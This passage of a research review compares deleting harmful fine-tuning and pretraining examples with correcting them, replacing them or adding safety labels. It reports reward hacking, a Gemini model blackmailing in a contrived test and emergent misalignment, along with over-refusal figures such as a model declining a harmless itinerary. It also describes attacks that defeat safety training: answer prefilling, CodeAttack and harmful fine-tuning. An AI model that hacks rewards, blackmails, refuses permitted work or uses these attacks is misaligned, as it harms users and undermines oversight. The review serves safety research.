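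Correction also beat deletion with a different model and with different bad data. The researcher repeated the medical experiment on Google's Gemma 4 12B, and trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice. Another experiment used examples of reward hacking, or exploiting the way a task is scored instead of doing it properly. Each experiment compared removing a quarter of the bad examples with replacing their answers with good ones.

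| Experiment | Measure | Correction compared with deletion | 95% interval | Deletion compared with no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B, medical advice | Misaligned answers | 5.1 points lower | 3.6 to 6.7 | 0.7 points lower |
| Qwen2.5-14B, financial advice | Misaligned answers | 14.9 points lower | 3.4 to 26.4 | 4.0 points lower |
| Qwen2.5-14B, reward hacking | Hacking score out of 100 | 21.0 points lower | 7.9 to 34.0 | 0.2 points lower |

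Correcting harmful examples did better than deleting them in all three comparisons, but the size of the advantage is uncertain. The 95% confidence intervals are wide because each is based on only three pairs of training runs, so it has to extend about 4.3 standard errors on each side of the average, instead of the 1.96 used for a large sample. On financial advice, for example, the true advantage could be small or very large.

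In the reward-hacking experiment, the model barely learned to hack with the adapter settings from the medical experiment, so the researcher switched to a much larger adapter for the comparison. Training on all 605 hacking examples, mixed with as many harmless ones, then raised the model's hacking score from 20.9 to 63.5. Removing 151 of the hacking examples left the score unchanged, while replacing them with honest attempts at the same tasks lowered it by 21 points. The researcher had decided in advance that a success had to undo at least half of the increase, or 21.3 points, and so counts the result as unresolved. The reduction missed that target by a third of a point, but this matters less than the fact that its interval is well above zero.

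These models also never became broadly misaligned, with misalignment rates between 0.8% and 1.4% on the 56 general questions under every treatment. The experiment therefore shows that good examples can weaken the specific habit that bad examples teach, but not that they prevent it from spreading. Honest attempts at other tasks worked as well as honest attempts at the same tasks, but the tasks followed a limited number of templates, so the other tasks were often similar to the originals.

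### Choosing which examples to correct

A developer may not be able to correct every bad example, so the researcher tested whether some are more worth correcting than others. A judge scored the medical answers for harmfulness, and the researcher corrected the 1,712 most harmful instead of a random quarter. This lowered the misalignment rate by a further 3.5 points. The same approach lowered it by a further 2.2 points with Gemma and made no measurable difference with financial advice.

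The researcher also tried training data attribution, a family of methods that estimate how much each training example influences a model's behaviour. The best method's predictions had a correlation of 0.87 with the measured effects of deleting groups of examples and retraining, but only on the ten groups used to develop it. On 20 new groups, the correlation was −0.05, no better than random scores. Of the 685 examples this method ranked highest, 159 were harmless chat. Correcting all 685 gave a misalignment rate of 25.1%, compared with 22.3% for correcting the judge's top 685. Attribution took nearly 12 hours on an expensive processor, while the judge cost a few dollars.

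Attribution has worked better elsewhere. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) trained models on bad career advice, which produced a misalignment rate of about 45%. Removing a random 20% of the examples barely changed that rate, while removing the 20% that attribution ranked as most influential reduced it to about 40%. They trained 12 models for each test, so this result is less likely to be due to chance. The five-point reduction is still smaller than the nine points achieved by correcting randomly chosen examples in the medical experiment, although the models and data were different.

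### Correcting a model after the bad training

In the earlier experiments, the good and bad examples were in the same dataset. The researcher also took the models trained on all the bad medical advice and trained them for another 107 steps on 1,712 good examples. These were either corrected answers to the original medical questions, correct answers to other medical questions, or ordinary chat.

| Further training | Misaligned answers |
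|---|---|
| None | 28.5% |
| Ordinary chat | 14.9% |
| Correct answers to other medical questions | 2.5% |
| Corrections of the original medical questions | 2.4% |

The same 1,712 corrections lowered the rate only to 19.5% as part of the mixture, but to 2.4% when they came last. Dubiński and colleagues also found that good data worked much better after the bad data than alongside it. The quality of medical advice recovered too, though not completely. On GPT-5.6 Luna's scale, the models trained on corrections scored 10.5 points below the original model's 85.5.

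Training on ordinary chat halved the misalignment rate, even though the chat had no connection to the problem. Medical answers did much better, and the corrections beat chat by 12.5 points (interval 5.8 to 19.2). Rao and colleagues linked answer length to lasting repair, but length is unlikely to explain this difference because the researcher had chosen chat examples of similar length.

The training loss suggests an explanation. At the start of the extra training, it averaged about 1.5 on the medical answers but only 0.6 on the chat. The researcher infers that the misaligned model had little to learn from ordinary chat, which it already predicted well, and that the good medical answers corrected it more because it predicted them poorly. This fits the broader pattern that training changes a model most where its predictions are wrong.

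After this kind of repair, it no longer mattered whether the good answers addressed the original questions. The two medical datasets differed by 0.1 points (interval −1.5 to +1.3). A developer who discovers the problem late could therefore repair the model with new medical answers, without first finding every bad example. The researcher didn't test whether the repair survives further training.

### Is correction just a way of adding good data?

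These controls raise the objection that correction may beat deletion only because it adds good answers to the training data. Deletion adds none, so it would lose to any treatment that adds good answers, whether or not those answers correct the bad examples.

The researcher accepts much of this. Good answers to new medical questions gave part of the benefit, and good answers about bicycles and pets gave about two thirds of it. When the good answers came after the bad training, it made no difference which medical questions they addressed. The specific advantages of correcting the original questions were a few points less misalignment, which the experiments couldn't establish firmly, and better advice on medical questions. The researcher replies that the practical conclusion still holds, because a developer who has found bad examples has to do something with them, and deletion alone never changed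 the misalignment rate by more than four points in any setting.

That reply is fair, but it changes the recommendation. The experiments support adding good answers more strongly than rewriting particular bad ones. A developer could delete the bad examples and add good ones from the same field, which might be cheaper than correcting each bad answer and would probably give much of the benefit. An advantage of correction is that the bad examples show which questions need good answers.

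Good data also varies in how useful it is, contrary to one reading of the objection. Human answers about bicycles did little, and ordinary chat repaired models much less well than medical answers did. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) gives a starker example, in which models carried behaviour from the field they had trained on into another where it was inappropriate. Adding general safety data left misalignment high on a privacy test, but adding 50 good privacy examples to the 1,000 original training examples reduced it to the level of the model before fine-tuning. This shows that a small amount of relevant data can reduce misalignment when a larger amount of general data doesn't, though the 50 examples came from the same field as the test and may have fixed only that field.

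### What the scores missed

A developer who relied on standard medical exams would have missed this. The researcher gave the original Qwen model and 17 of the fine-tuned ones multiple-choice tests, including MedQA, which uses questions from medical licensing exams. The fine-tuned models' MedQA scores differed from the original's by at most 0.31 points, and their combined scores on other clinical questions differed by less than one point. But GPT-4o rated the same fine-tuned models' written medical advice between 36 and 55, compared with 93 for the original. The models apparently retained their medical knowledge but had learned to give bad advice anyway, which a test of knowledge can't detect.

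Counting incoherent answers as well changed no model's misalignment rate by more than 2.4 points, but a single rate can't show what kind of misbehaviour remains. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) measured eight kinds separately in 8 open models and 13 fine-tuning datasets, and found that models with similar overall rates could behave very differently. Corrections might therefore reduce some kinds of misalignment and leave others. The researcher also didn't look for hidden triggers like those Dubiński and colleagues found, which could affect models trained on corrected examples as much as models trained with the harmful examples deleted.

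The experiment's small scale also limits what it can show. Except for the reward-hacking models, every model had a rank-1 adapter on a single layer, which is close to the smallest change fine-tuning can make. Larger adapters or full fine-tuning could give different results. Three training runs per dataset are enough to detect the main effect but not to settle most of the smaller comparisons. The bad examples were also unusually easy to identify, since the judge separated them from the harmless chat almost perfectly. Real datasets contain subtler problems, which a rewriter may miss. One person did the work, and no other group has repeated it yet.

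### When a rewrite keeps the harm

Developers face the same choice in pretraining, the first stage of training, when they can either remove unsafe documents or rewrite them. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) compared the options by training models on different versions of the same web data. Each model then went through ordinary safety training and then fine-tuning on GSM8K, after which the researchers measured how often attacks succeeded.

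| Pretraining data | Attack success |
|---|---|
| All the web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| The safest text plus rewritten versions of moderately unsafe text | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusals based on the most harmful text | 25.1% |
| The same, plus lessons about why some behaviour is harmful | 20.0% |

Filtering made the models easier to attack than no filtering did, and rewriting made them harder to attack, with almost no change in average scores on general ability tests. The researchers think that a model that has never seen unsafe material doesn't learn how to respond to it. However, the refusals and moral lessons together accounted for more of the improvement than the rewritten text did. The extra caution may also have led to unnecessary refusals. The researchers report no increase in over-refusal, but Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Safe Data* that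 the released model declined to write an itinerary for Japan in the style of Shakespeare, saying the style was culturally inappropriate for the trip.

Li and colleagues also report a case in which rewriting harmful text did worse than deleting it. They trained tiny models from scratch on text about a small invented world of drugs and their effects. Text that named a drug and then its effect counted as harmless, even when the effect was bad, because patients need to know about side effects. Text that started from a bad effect, such as heart failure, and then named a drug that would cause it counted as harmful, because a reader could use it to hurt someone. The researchers either deleted the harmful text or rewrote it to describe the act as dangerous.

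When an attacker supplied the first word of the answer, the models gave harmful information 30.6% of the time after deletion and 43.0% after rewriting. After further fine-tuning on harmless data, the rates rose to 43.2% and 62.0%. Even after deletion, the models could work out some of the harmful answers from the text about side effects. Removing that text as well brought both rates close to zero, but accuracy on safe questions fell from 73% to 54%.

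The difference probably comes from what the rewritten text contained. Bad medical advice is harmful because it is false, so replacing the false claim with a true one removes the harm. The harmful text in Li and colleagues' world was true, and the rewritten version still named the drug, with a warning. A developer correcting that kind of answer has to remove the dangerous information, even if the result is closer to a refusal.

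## Why does deleting harmful examples sometimes change so little?

In the medical experiment, deleting half of the bad advice lowered the misalignment rate by only about two points. The simplest explanation is that the model could learn the same thing from the remaining half. But deletion has also failed when researchers removed many more examples than just those that visibly showed the behaviour. A model may learn a behaviour from data that seem unrelated to it, or may already have it before fine-tuning begins.

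### Seven behaviours and four ways to trace them

In July 2026, Rosser and Lee tried to trace seven behaviours to their source in the training data of OLMo 3, an open model. They took a 7-billion-parameter version that had finished pretraining and mid-training, a further stage heavy in mathematics, code and reasoning, and trained an adapter on about 25,000 examples from the official supervised fine-tuning (SFT) dataset. The seven behaviours became more common: using bold text and similar formatting, presenting both sides of a question, citing ethical frameworks, leaning liberal, favouring the Chinese government's positions, telling users that their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests.

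They scored every training example for each behaviour in four ways. A judge model read the example and rated how much it might encourage the behaviour. A probe, a simple classifier, checked for signs of the behaviour in the model's activations (the numbers it computes as it processes text). An activation-based method checked whether fine-tuning had shifted the activations in the same direction on the example as on prompts that bring out the behaviour. EK-FAC, which required the most computation of the methods run on their own hardware, estimated each example's influence from gradients, which are used to adjust a model during training.

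Rosser and Lee removed the 10% of examples with the highest scores, retrained the model and compared it with one retrained after removing the same number at random. They repeated this with 25%. For most behaviours, targeted removal did no better than random removal. Only about 0.2% of the examples contained a phrase like "your feelings are valid", yet removing the top 10% didn't make the model use such phrases any less. The clear exception was refusal, which targeted removal reduced. Targeted removal also seemed to work for ethical frameworks, but the resulting model scored like one without fine-tuning on every other behaviour too, so its training had probably gone wrong.

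The scoring methods did work on an easier problem. Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless chats. This mixture produced emergent misalignment, and they used each method to choose 6,000 examples to remove. The third column below follows from their counts.

| How they chose the examples to remove | Risky examples removed | Risky share of what remained | Misaligned answers |
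|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0 | 50% | 18.7% |
| At random | 3,019 | 50% | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 29% | 12.2% |
| Activations | 4,058 | 32% | 6.1% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 24% | 2.7% |
| Judge | 5,837 | 3% | 0.0% |
| Known labels | 6,000 | 0% | 0.0% |

Deletion can therefore work very well when the bad examples come from one recognisable source and the filter finds nearly all of them. In the medical experiment, however, at least half of the bad advice always remained.

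### Behaviour the model already had

Rosser and Lee also trained the model only on coding problems, or only on reasoning and science problems. Most of the behaviours still appeared, including the liberal lean, though formatting and validating feelings were less prominent. Refusal did not increase. When they combined the coding data with the examples ranked in the top quarter for refusal, refusal came back, which is good evidence that it had come from those examples.

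Their best guess is that the model had already learned to imitate an assistant during mid-training, including an assistant's habits and opinions, and that almost any fine-tuning brings out this character. If so, deleting harmful examples from the fine-tuning data can't remove habits that those examples didn't teach. As evidence for this guess, they found that the model without fine-tuning behaved more like the fine-tuned one if they started its reasoning with "Okay," or counted only its usable answers. For some behaviours, this eliminated the difference entirely.

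Stripping the bold markers from the training data didn't help either. Rosser and Lee's retrained model used bold in as many answers as before. This is evidence against a general rule that editing data works better than deleting it, but the result is disputed. A commenter who attempted a quick replication found that removing bold from the right examples did help. The commenter also measured bold in 69% of the starting model's answers, compared with 29% in the original experiment, and warned that the replication might have subtle errors.

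Another objection was that OLMo 3's mid-training data closely resemble its SFT data, so the model may have seen much of the deleted material already. Rosser and Lee had already repeated the removal for two behaviours on a version without mid-training, and filtering worked somewhat better there, especially for telling users that their feelings are valid. The objection therefore explains part of the result. A different commenter suggested that cues to the assistant's character are spread through the text in ways nobody can read. The team replied that they suspected subtle differences of meaning in a related case, phantom transfer, and that an expert might be able to spot them. They also agreed that their findings don't apply to filtering before pretraining.

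A more basic limitation is that the fine-tuned model was a poor assistant. Only 49% of its answers were usable, compared with 98% for the official version of OLMo 3 after full SFT. Models that scored lower on the behaviours often scored lower as assistants too, so a drop in a behaviour such as ethical language may only mean that the model had stopped answering the question.

### Dropping prompts or swapping their answers

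Josh Engels and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who also supervised Rosser and Lee's project, compared deletion with replacement in an informal research update in June 2026. They studied three traits of Gemini 3 Flash: it sometimes doubted that the year was 2026, blackmailed someone in a highly contrived test, and expressed negative emotion when a user kept telling it that it was wrong.

Their method needs two sets of answers to the same prompts, one that produces a trait and one that doesn't. They fine-tuned the Gemini 3 Flash base model on 10,000 prompts from OLMo 3's SFT data, using either new answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro or the dataset's existing answers, which came from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. Date confusion and blackmail persisted with Gemini's answers but not with the existing ones. Since the prompts were the same, the answers must have made the difference. Answers from two other models,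 Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1, didn't produce the traits either.

Engels and Nanda then looked for small groups of prompts that mattered most. For date confusion, they picked the 734 prompts where either answer mentioned a date. For blackmail, they picked the 540 where either answer involved roleplay. Both groups gave the same pattern:

| Answers to the small group of prompts | Answers to all other prompts | Trait after training |
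|---|---|---|
| Gemini's | Gemini's | Present |
| Existing answers from other models | Gemini's | Absent |
| None, because the prompts were dropped | Gemini's | Almost unchanged |
| Gemini's | Existing answers from other models | Present |

Replacing 5 to 7% of the answers removed the trait, while deleting the same examples had almost no effect. This may be partly because deletion only removes a push towards the trait, while replacement also adds a push away from it. Suppose 100 examples each push a model one unit towards a trait. Deleting 50 leaves a push of 50, but replacing them with 50 examples that push equally hard the other way leaves none. If a push of 50 is enough to produce the trait, deletion will seem to do nothing. Real training is more complicated, but the same reasoning could also explain why replacing Llama 3's unsafe answers with refusals did so much more than excluding them.

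The experiments also helped narrow down why filtering fails. Engels and Nanda had started with seven possible explanations.

| Possible explanation | What the results suggest |
|---|---|
| Mild examples of the trait slip past the filter, and the model generalises from them | Still possible |
| The model infers from its remaining training answers what kind of assistant it is, and that kind of assistant has the trait | Still possible, with mild support |
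| The model absorbs hidden traits from unrelated text written by a model with the same starting weights (subliminal learning) | Less likely, because the two Gemini models started from different weights |
| Pretraining taught the model what "Gemini" is like, and SFT tells it that it is Gemini | Less likely in simple forms, because the three traits behaved differently |
| The SFT prompts don't settle how the model should behave in the test, so it falls back on pretraining | Unlikely for date confusion and blackmail |
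| Some prompts cause the trait whatever the answers are | Unlikely for date confusion and blackmail |
| Pretraining fixed the trait, so no SFT data could change it | Unlikely for date confusion and blackmail |

The mild support comes from mixing the two sets of answers at random. Date confusion rose smoothly with the share of Gemini answers, as it might if every answer gave the model a little evidence about its character. But mild examples that a filter missed could have the same effect, and Engels and Nanda don't claim to have distinguished between the two explanations.

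Almost every group of answers that Engels and Nanda swapped changed the blackmail rate, and adding Gemini's answers to just 89 safety prompts raised it. The effect is less specific than their proposed explanation, which is that Gemini blackmails because it likes to roleplay. For date confusion, only the group that mentioned dates had more effect than expected. Negative emotion fell when the prompts changed and hardly depended on who wrote the answers, so replacing answers might not fix it.

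The replaced answers also weren't necessarily bad. For example, a story that Gemini wrote in character may not have contained any blackmail. The experiment is good evidence that replacing answers can work where deleting them doesn't, but a developer who corrected only visibly unsafe answers might not have replaced these.

### Preference labels that point the wrong way

Deletion was much more successful in Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), where Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri traced a harmful behaviour to specific preference pairs. OLMo 2 7B refused harmful requests after SFT. After DPO, it still refused most plain requests, but often complied if the user added a formatting instruction. For example, it refused every time it was asked for a message spreading false information about a competitor, but complied 95% of the time when the request also set a 50-word limit.

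GPT-4o had chosen the preferred answers in the DPO data, and in many pairs it had picked an answer that complied with a harmful request over one that refused. Xiao and Aranguri built a probe from 150 prompts that showed the problem and used it to rank all 378,000 pairs. Retraining the model after deleting the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs, about 8% of the data, reduced harmful answers by 63%. Swapping the labels on those pairs instead, so that the refusal became the preferred answer, reduced them by 78%.

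A label swap corrects an example without anyone having to write a safe answer, because the dataset already contains one. Unlike deletion, swapping slightly reduced the model's mathematical ability. According to the main text, deletion did no harm on XSTest, the over-refusal test, but in the appendix's results, deletion and swapping both slightly increased over-refusal. The increase is unsurprising, since one of the five highest-ranked pairs was a request for a poem mocking a public figure's appearance. Swapping its labels trains the model to refuse a request that many people would consider acceptable satire.

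The largest reduction, 84%, came from deleting every pair that contained an answer from any of four source models. This result isn't fairly comparable with the other two, because the deletion probably removed much more data. If the 20 models that wrote the answers had contributed equally, dropping four would have removed about 37% of the pairs.

Deletion probably worked here because the model already refused these requests before DPO, so removing the pairs that taught it to comply left that behaviour in place. In the Gemini experiments, by contrast, the answers that remained after deletion could still produce the trait. Ai2, which develops OLMo, reports that Goodfire later found a similar fault in Dolci, Ai2's newer training data, where some pairs preferred an answer that complied with a harmful request over one that didn't.

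### Removing knowledge before a model learns it

The strongest case for deletion comes from pretraining, where developers can remove documents about a dangerous subject before the model has learned anything about it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (*Deep Ignorance*, 2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, with and without biology documents that could help someone build a weapon. Their filter flagged documents containing suspicious terms. In the lighter of two versions, a small classifier then reviewed the flagged documents from the last stage of training so that harmless ones could stay.

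*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar experiment at Anthropic with text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Both teams used questions from WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to such weapons, on which guessing scores 25%. The last row of the table shows how much of each model's score above that level disappeared.

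| | O'Brien and colleagues, lighter filter | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Score without filtering | 43.6% | 33.7% |
| Score with filtering | 33.9% | 30.8% |
| Loss of score above guessing | 52% | 33% |

Filtering barely changed general ability. O'Brien and colleagues' model lost one point on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and gained slightly on three other tests. Chen and colleagues found no significant losses, though their mathematics results were noisy. Chen and colleagues' headline reduction of 33% is a drop of only 2.9 points, because the unfiltered model had little knowledge of the filtered subject.

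Chen and colleagues also found that a filter that does well in testing can fail on real data. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions was the most accurate classifier on test documents written by a language model. But when they added it as a second check on real pretraining data, the resulting model's score on the dangerous questions rose slightly. They suspect that real documents differed too much from the test ones. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested more precise deletion. They removed medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and found that deleting individual tokens did less damage to other abilities than deleting whole documents.

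The main advantage of removing knowledge this early is that it is hard to put back. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the kind of biology papers they had removed. The models' scores rose but stayed below the unfiltered model's, according to the announcement from EleutherAI, which led the work. Another safeguard, circuit breaking, trains a finished model to disrupt its internal processing of dangerous topics. It failed even when the model was fine-tuned on ordinary Wikipedia text.

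The filtered models lacked dangerous knowledge, but nothing had taught them to decline to use it when someone else supplied it. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer in the prompt, the models answered well.

Replacing the dangerous documents with false ones was not clearly better than deleting them. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite biology papers with false details. Unlike the medical corrections, these papers were meant to teach models the wrong facts. Adding them to the training data often raised scores on the dangerous questions compared with filtering alone. The researchers suspect that the fake papers made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

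### Why a fact is easier to remove than a habit

These results seem to conflict with *Safety Pretraining*, where filtering made models easier to attack. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the two kinds of experiment removed different things. A precise scientific fact appears in few documents, and a model that never sees them can't learn it otherwise. But a tendency to be rude or to comply with harmful requests doesn't depend on any particular document. Every helpful answer in a dataset trains a model to do what the user asks, so the model can learn to comply with harmful requests without ever seeing one.

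O'Brien and colleagues tested this idea on two 1.7-billion-parameter models from *Safety Pretraining*, one trained on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. The filtered model was only slightly more resistant to fine-tuning on harmful answers, and it was much more vulnerable to prompts that included several examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests. The models were small, and they present their explanation as speculation, but it also fits the fine-tuning experiments. Most of OLMo 3's habits remained after deletion because the model could have learned them from the rest of the data or from its earlier training.

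Facts can survive deletion for the same reason. In Li and colleagues' invented world, models worked out harmful answers from text about side effects. The success of deletion may therefore depend less on whether the target is a fact or a habit than on whether the model can get it from another source.

### Teaching a model to judge its own text

Li and colleagues conclude from this that safe data alone can't produce a safe model, and that pretraining should also teach the model what to do when its own text becomes dangerous. Their method, Safety Reflection Pretraining, splits the pretraining text into passages of up to about 100 words, and a small guard model writes a label after each one. Safe passages get the label "Safe". For an unsafe passage, the label names the type of harm and is followed by a marker that ends the text, so the model practises stopping there. The fine-tuning examples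 contain the same labels.

In the invented world, they added these labels to the filtered data and repeated the attacks.

| Training data | Attack success when the attacker supplies the first word | Attack success after harmless fine-tuning | Accuracy on safe questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful text deleted | 30.6% | 43.2% | About 73% |
| All mentions of bad effects deleted | Near zero | Near zero | 54% |
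| Harmful text deleted, safety labels added | 7.6% | 2.2% | 75% |

The labels provided most of the heavier filter's safety benefit without its loss of useful knowledge. The model could still make the dangerous inference, but the labels trained it to detect that inference and stop.

Li and colleagues then trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens of real web text with labels. They compared it with a standard model and with SafeLM, the model released with *Safety Pretraining*. After all three were fine-tuned on harmful examples, attacks succeeded more than 75% of the time against the two comparison models and 7% of the time against the model trained with labels. SafeLM's training data and later training also differed, so its result doesn't isolate the effect of labels. A better comparison is with a version that had labels only in fine-tuning, which caught 80% of unsafe answers,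 while the version with labels throughout caught 91%.

However, the 7% figure depends on two protections that only a company controlling access to its model can enforce. Li and colleagues mixed about 30 of each model's original fine-tuning examples into the attacker's data, and they made the labelled model begin every answer with a safety label. Without these protections, attacks on the labelled model succeeded 79.5% of the time. Training had taught the model to check its answers, and an attacker with the weights could undo that much more easily than anyone could teach O'Brien and colleagues' models the biology they had never learned.

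## Do corrected answers beat trained refusals?

Training on corrected answers usually makes a model more useful than training on refusals does, but there is much less evidence that it makes the model safer. On clearly harmful requests, refusal training often gives some of the lowest harmful-response rates, but it also makes the model decline some harmless questions and sometimes weakens its reasoning.

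### The case for refusals

A refusal is easy to get right because "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" contains no dangerous details, whatever the question. A developer can therefore use it thousands of times without checking each copy. But a corrected answer to a question about poisons needs a checker that can identify dangerous details, which a guard model may fail to do.

Refusals are also quick to train on because they are short. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found that training on 1,000 safety examples with long reasoning took 1.47 times as long as training on 1,000 short refusals.

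Trained refusals can also work very well. Llama 3's harmful-response rate was 0.58% when refusals replaced its own unsafe answers, so corrected answers would have had little room to improve on it.

### Why refusals spread to harmless questions

The best-known drawback of training refusals is over-refusal. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) attributes it to the model learning to associate refusal with words and phrases in harmful training prompts. Words such as "inject", "drop" and "execute" can signal an attack, but they are also ordinary database commands. The proposed remedy is to write harmless training prompts that contain the same triggers and answer them normally. In a test with Llama 2, this improved safety and led to far fewer refusals of harmless prompts than mixing in general harmless examples did.

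*Refuse without Refusal* finds that the refusal statement, rather than the reasons given for it, contributes significantly to false refusals. Formulaic openings can have a similar effect even if they don't refuse anything. This is a good reason to explain the problem instead of apologising, although explaining why a request is dangerous still doesn't give the user a useful answer.

### When only the first few words are safe

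Another weakness of refusal training is that it may change little beyond the start of an answer. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this with Llama 2 and Gemma, two older families of open models. Given 330 harmful instructions, the chat version of Llama 2 7B began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

They then tested the base version of Llama 2, which had no safety training, with and without supplying the first words of its answer. Its harmful-response rate was 68.6% when it wrote its own opening and 2.1% when it had to continue from "I apologize, but I cannot". Base models learn this pattern from ordinary text, where people who start by declining rarely go on to help. Safety training can therefore make a model look safe just by making it more likely to open with an apology.

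The same shortcut makes the training easy to undo. When Qi and colleagues supplied the opening of a harmful answer instead, the chat models' harmful-response rates rose from near zero to more than 50% as the opening got longer. Fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples raised Llama 2's rate from 1.5% to 87.9% in six training steps and changed the first few tokens most.

Ordinary training doesn't correct this because it rarely shows the model a harmful opening. People who write example answers don't start helping with a crime and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so training rarely penalizes what it would write after one.

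Tian et al. (2026), in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, fine-tuned a coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, on harmful data and tested it on 110 harmful requests. Even when the model was very likely to open with a refusal, it often went on to give harmful content.

Ordinary corrections share this weakness because they are also safe from the first word. Whether safety training is shallow or deep depends more on where in an answer the safe text begins than on whether that text refuses or helps.

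### Training a model to stop anywhere

Decoupled Refusal Training, the method in *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe* (2024), keeps the refusals but moves them. Each training example has a harmful prompt $x$, a safe answer $y_s$ and a harmful answer $y_h$. The loss has two parts:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y_s \mid x, y_{h,<k})\big] \;-\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{|y_h|} \log \pi_\theta(\text{sorry} \mid x, y_{h,<t})\Big]$$

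The first part of the loss trains the model to continue with the safe answer after seeing the prompt and a piece of the harmful answer, cut off at a random point $k$. The second part trains it to write "sorry" as the next token at every position in the harmful answer. A harmful answer of 200 tokens therefore trains the model to stop at 200 positions, whereas a single cut trains it to stop at only one. Both parts use the harmful tokens only as context and don't train the model to write them.

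The researchers trained Llama 3 70B on 60,000 ordinary examples and 3,000 harmful prompts, then manually graded its answers to six kinds of attack. Four of the attacks need only a prompt, and the other two need access to the model itself. CodeAttack, one of the prompt-only attacks, hides the harmful request in a code-completion task.

| Safety training | CodeAttack success | Average, four prompt attacks | Average, two attacks with model access |
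|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safe answers | 86.0% | 63.6% | 84.5% |
| Safe answers after harmful openings | 88.0% | 55.8% | 30.5% |
| "Sorry" at every position | 28.0% | 17.6% | 8.5% |
| Both | 21.5% | 11.8% | 3.0% |

Training on harmful openings alone helped mainly against the attacks with model access, and training the model to predict "sorry" at every position accounted for most of the improvement against the others. The harmful answers alone don't explain the gain, because DPO on the same safe and harmful answers did not reduce CodeAttack's success. The trained model also usually stopped before giving any harmful steps, which addresses the main worry about late refusals.

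The average score on three tests of helpfulness barely changed, from 81.9 to 81.4. When the researchers applied the method to Llama 3 70B Instruct, which Meta had already trained for safety, attack success fell from 34.9% to 2.2%, but the average helpfulness score fell by 2.3 points.

Those tests contain few questions that look dangerous. On XSTest, the over-refusal rate rose from 18.8% to 64.0%. Adding 200 XSTest prompts to the training data brought it back to 18.0%, while average attack success rose from 8.8% to 13.2%. The final test used the remaining XSTest prompts, which closely resemble the 200 in training, so over-refusal may have fallen less on other harmless questions. Still, the result suggests that a developer can undo much of the over-refusal caused by refusal training with a few harmless examples, without correcting any harmful ones.

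### Short refusals and reasoned ones

Safety training can have another drawback for reasoning models. Huang and colleagues trained three 32-billion-parameter reasoning models on either of two sets of 1,000 safety examples. In their own dataset, DirectRefusal, every harmful prompt is followed by the same one-line reasoning, "I should not answer this question!", and then a refusal. The other set uses harmful prompts from SafeChain, with long reasoning about each request before the answer.

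They measured safety on 1,000 harmful prompts from BeaverTails. The table also gives accuracy on GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions.

| Model | Safety data | Harmful-response rate | GPQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | None | 60.4% | 59% |
| | DirectRefusal | 0.8% | 35% |
| | SafeChain | 30.8% | 52% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | None | 50.7% | 56% |
| | DirectRefusal | 6.3% | 40% |
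| | SafeChain | 42.1% | 55% |
| LIMO-32B | None | 29.5% | 49% |
| | DirectRefusal | 1.2% | 35% |
| | SafeChain | 30.5% | 41% |

Training on DirectRefusal's short refusals made s1.1-32B much safer than training on SafeChain did, but it also harmed the model's reasoning much more. Average accuracy on GPQA and two mathematics tests fell from 63.4% to 56.3% with SafeChain and to 32.5% with DirectRefusal, which is below the 40.8% that the underlying Qwen model scored before it was trained to reason. Huang and colleagues call this loss of reasoning accuracy the "safety tax".

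The safety comparison somewhat favours DirectRefusal, because its training prompts, unlike SafeChain's, came from the same source as the test. The comparison also didn't include an over-refusal test, although the models trained only on harmful prompts. One test question asks for the Spanish equivalent of "the f word". The classifier labelled the original model's correct answer as harmful, and the refusal-trained model got credit for declining, so some of the measured improvement is probably over-refusal.

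The loss in reasoning accuracy also varies widely. Lee and colleagues repeated the comparison on seven smaller models, training a small adapter instead of all the weights. DirectRefusal lowered average reasoning accuracy by 0.2 to 4.7 points on six of them and raised it by 1.9 points on the seventh. Training only an adapter may explain the smaller losses, although the models also differed.

| Model | Safety data | Harmful answers, StrongREJECT | Harmless XSTest prompts refused | Average reasoning accuracy |
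|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | None | 4.5% | 0.4% | 76.1% |
| | DirectRefusal | 1.9% | 37.6% | 78.0% |
| | SafeChain | 39.0% | 1.2% | 78.7% |
| R1-8B | None | 54.0% | 0.4% | 67.7% |
| | DirectRefusal | 0.6% | 50.0% | 62.9% |
| | SafeChain | 46.3% | 1.6% | 64.1% |

SafeChain made Qwen3-8B and the three smaller Qwen3 models much less safe on these direct requests, so long, careful reasoning in the training data doesn't guarantee a safer model. One possible reason, described in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025), is that a reasoning model has a tendency to refuse early in its reasoning, but loses it just before it answers.

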